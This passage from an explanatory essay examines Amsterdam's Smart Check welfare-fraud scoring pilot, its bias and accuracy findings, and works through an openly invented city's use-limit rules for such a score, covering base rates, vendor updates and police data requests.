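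The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed.

The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports doubts it would have removed the bias.

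The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Its account of the model's accuracy is hard to reconcile with that of Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse published its code and figures, which is a reason to trust its version more, but the city had to run the tests for Lighthouse and could not fully reproduce the city's own earlier results.

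Both accounts of bias may be right. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications to detect such a gap reliably. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, and collecting that many applications might have taken about that long.

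### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. But no pilot can provide certainty, and nobody had decided how much doubt was acceptable. The city executive had agreed to discuss the question with the council only in October 2023, in a letter to the audit office (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

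The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. It had discovered their own bias only by testing their decisions in bulk, and complaints would probably not have revealed it. In a draft letter from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam counted 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people from 2021 to 2023. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description.

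In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop large-scale profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission thinks filtering people by characteristics such as postcode, education or income can easily lead to prohibited distinctions. Smart Check avoided postcodes but used income.

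Amnesty International wants a legal ban on such systems and wants governments to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). The government has not gone nearly that far, and even a discrimination test that the commission had pushed for remains voluntary (DutchNews, *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push*, 2026). De Zwart has suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A false positive would then mean little more than an unnecessary letter.

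### A use limit for an invented city

Suppose a city called Lindwijk considers these objections and decides to buy a score anyway. Lindwijk and its figures are invented. Amsterdam's register entry described the purpose, the data and the human checks, but gave no threshold and no result that would end the pilot. Lindwijk's first draft includes both.

| Part of the limit | First draft |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a caseworker takes a closer look at an application for income support. Nobody may reject, reduce or delay a benefit because of the score. |
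| Population | Adults who apply for income support. |
| Permitted users | Caseworkers and auditors who have completed the training. |
| Role of the output | A score above 0.60 flags the file. A caseworker reads it for about 15 minutes, then clears it or sends it to an investigator. |
| Conditions | The caseworker records a reason either way. The investigator's first letter mentions the score and explains how to appeal to someone new to the case. The city keeps scores for five years. |
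| Review | Every quarter, auditors count how many flags were right and check 100 unflagged files at random. Every year, they compare wrong flags by sex, nationality and parenthood. |
| End of permission | Two years pass, the city replaces the model, fewer than 20% of a quarter's flags are right, or the score wrongly flags one group more than 1.25 times as often as another over a year. The head of audit orders the stop. |

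The figure of 1.25 is a political choice, so the elected council should vote on it before the launch, after hearing from people who receive benefits. The figure also has to suit the amount of data. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women a year, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. For a nationality with 500 applicants, chance could easily produce one, so the auditors would have to combine several years of data or accept some false alarms.

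### What happens to 10,000 applications

Lindwijk receives 10,000 applications a year, and 500 contain a material error, meaning one that would change the payment. The score catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 8% of the other applications.

| Stage | With a material error | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 9,500 |
| Flagged by the score | 300 | 760 |
| Still flagged after a caseworker's check | 255 | 228 |
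| Corrected on appeal | | about 34 |
| Never corrected | | about 194 |

Of the 1,060 flagged applications, 28% contain an error. Caseworkers clear 70% of the false flags and 15% of the true ones, so investigators receive 483 files, 53% of which contain an error. If 20% of the 228 people still wrongly flagged appeal and 75% of those appeals succeed, the city corrects about 34 cases. The remaining 194 people are about 2% of everyone whose application was correct.

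The caseworkers easily meet the condition for useful overrides, because they remove 532 wrong flags and only 45 right ones. They never see the 200 errors that the score misses, so 245 of the 500 errors go undetected.

Lindwijk can protect more people by improving the caseworkers' check than by encouraging appeals. If caseworkers cleared 85% of the false flags, they would spare another 114 people an investigation. If twice as many people appealed, the city would correct only about 34 more cases. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI. That reaction seems reasonable when, as in Lindwijk, appeals reach only 15% of the people who need them.

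All of this depends on the base rate. If only 3% of applications contained a material error, the share Amsterdam's Participation Council gave for fraud, only 19% of flagged applications would contain one. The score would fail Lindwijk's own 20% test, so the city should check a random sample of applications to estimate the base rate before it buys anything.

### Scoring people who already receive benefits

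In the first year, the finance department asks to score 10,000 existing recipients as well, spread evenly over the year. Only 1% of their files contain a material error, because the city has checked them before. By the base-rate formula, the score would flag 60 files correctly and 792 wrongly, so only 7% of the flags would be right.

Some cities score existing welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a system in Rotterdam that led to investigations of hundreds of people on welfare every year. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

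**The text** fails because it covers "adults who apply", and Lindwijk's recipients fill in a yearly form headed "application for continued support", so the finance department could honestly believe that the limit allows its plan.

The override reduces the harm but does not stop it. If caseworkers clear the same shares of files as before, they still send on 51 files with errors and about 238 without. They can clear individual files, but nobody has asked them whether the city should be scoring these people.

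**The review** catches the problem, though only just. The auditors count all flags together, and 360 of the year's 1,912 flags are right, or 19%. If the department had scored only 5,000 recipients, the combined figure would have been 22%, and the auditors would have passed a use in which 93% of flags were wrong. Lindwijk therefore rewrites the population clause:

The score covers adults who apply for income support and have not received it in the past 12 months. Nobody may score current recipients, even when they renew. Anyone who wants to add a group must first test the score on that group and get the council's approval. Auditors report the results for each group separately.

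### A provider's update

In June the provider installs a new version of the model overnight, as its maintenance contract allows. The new version counts a blank savings field as a warning sign, and it wrongly flags 16% of correct applications, up from 8%. At that rate, Lindwijk would get 1,820 flags a year, and only about one in six would be right.

The text fails again because permission ends if "the city replaces the model", and the city has not replaced it. The city may not know about the update. Amsterdam developed Smart Check itself, but Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) describes purchased algorithms as a blind spot for Dutch municipalities.

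The override is the first safeguard to work. Within days, caseworkers would probably notice that many flagged files had nothing wrong except a blank field, much as the hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed scores that were too low. But the draft has no instruction to report such patterns, and the extra flags reduce caseworkers' reading time from 15 minutes per file to less than nine.

A manager who watched only the share of flags that caseworkers cleared might miss the change, since it would rise from 54% to just 61%. The number of flags is a much better signal, because it would jump from about 20 a week to 35. The quarterly review would also catch the fault, but by then investigators could have pursued 57 more people without cause. The new clause uses the weekly count:

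Permission covers version 3.1 only. The provider gives 30 days' notice of any change, and version 3.1 stays in use until auditors have run both versions on the last 2,500 applications. Caseworkers report any repeated fault the same day. If the score flags more than 30 files a week for two weeks in a row, the head of audit suspends it.

Ordinary variation would rarely produce two such weeks in a row, though a sudden rise in applications could. An unnecessary suspension does little harm if caseworkers can screen applications without the score for a few days. Thirty days is too long to wait for an urgent security repair, so the contract also needs an exception for changes that do not alter any score in a fixed set of test files.

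### A request from the police

In September the police, who are looking for organised benefit fraud, ask for the names and scores of everyone the system has flagged. The draft lists who may use the score, and the police are not included. But they are asking only for a copy of the results, which the draft doesn't cover, so a helpful employee could send it without breaking any clause.

Neither of the other protections helps, because caseworkers cannot override a decision that the police make, and by the time auditors find out about the transfer, the city cannot take the data back. The list would also be a poor guide to fraud. Of the 1,060 people flagged in a year, 760 submitted applications without a material error, and some of the other 300 will have misread the form. If the police used the scores alone to predict who would commit a crime, they could also violate the AI Act's ban on crime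 prediction.

Only the text can prevent this disclosure, and even a well-written clause has limits. Lindwijk's internal policy cannot override a statute or a court order, so the clause has to make sure that the city discloses as little as possible:

> Nobody may give scores, flags or lists of flagged people to anyone except permitted users, the applicant concerned and the person deciding an appeal. If the law requires disclosure, the city's lawyer releases only the records the order covers, states in writing how many flags prove wrong, and reports the request to the council. The city deletes each score 12 months after the decision, or when any appeal or court case ends, if that is later.

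Deletion is the strongest part of the clause, because nobody can demand a score that no longer exists. But it replaces the draft's five-year storage period, which was meant for the auditors. If they found a fault in the third year, they could no longer look up everyone it had affected. Lindwijk could keep a copy of each model version so that auditors could recalculate old scores from the application files, but a determined prosecutor could then ask the city to recalculate them too.
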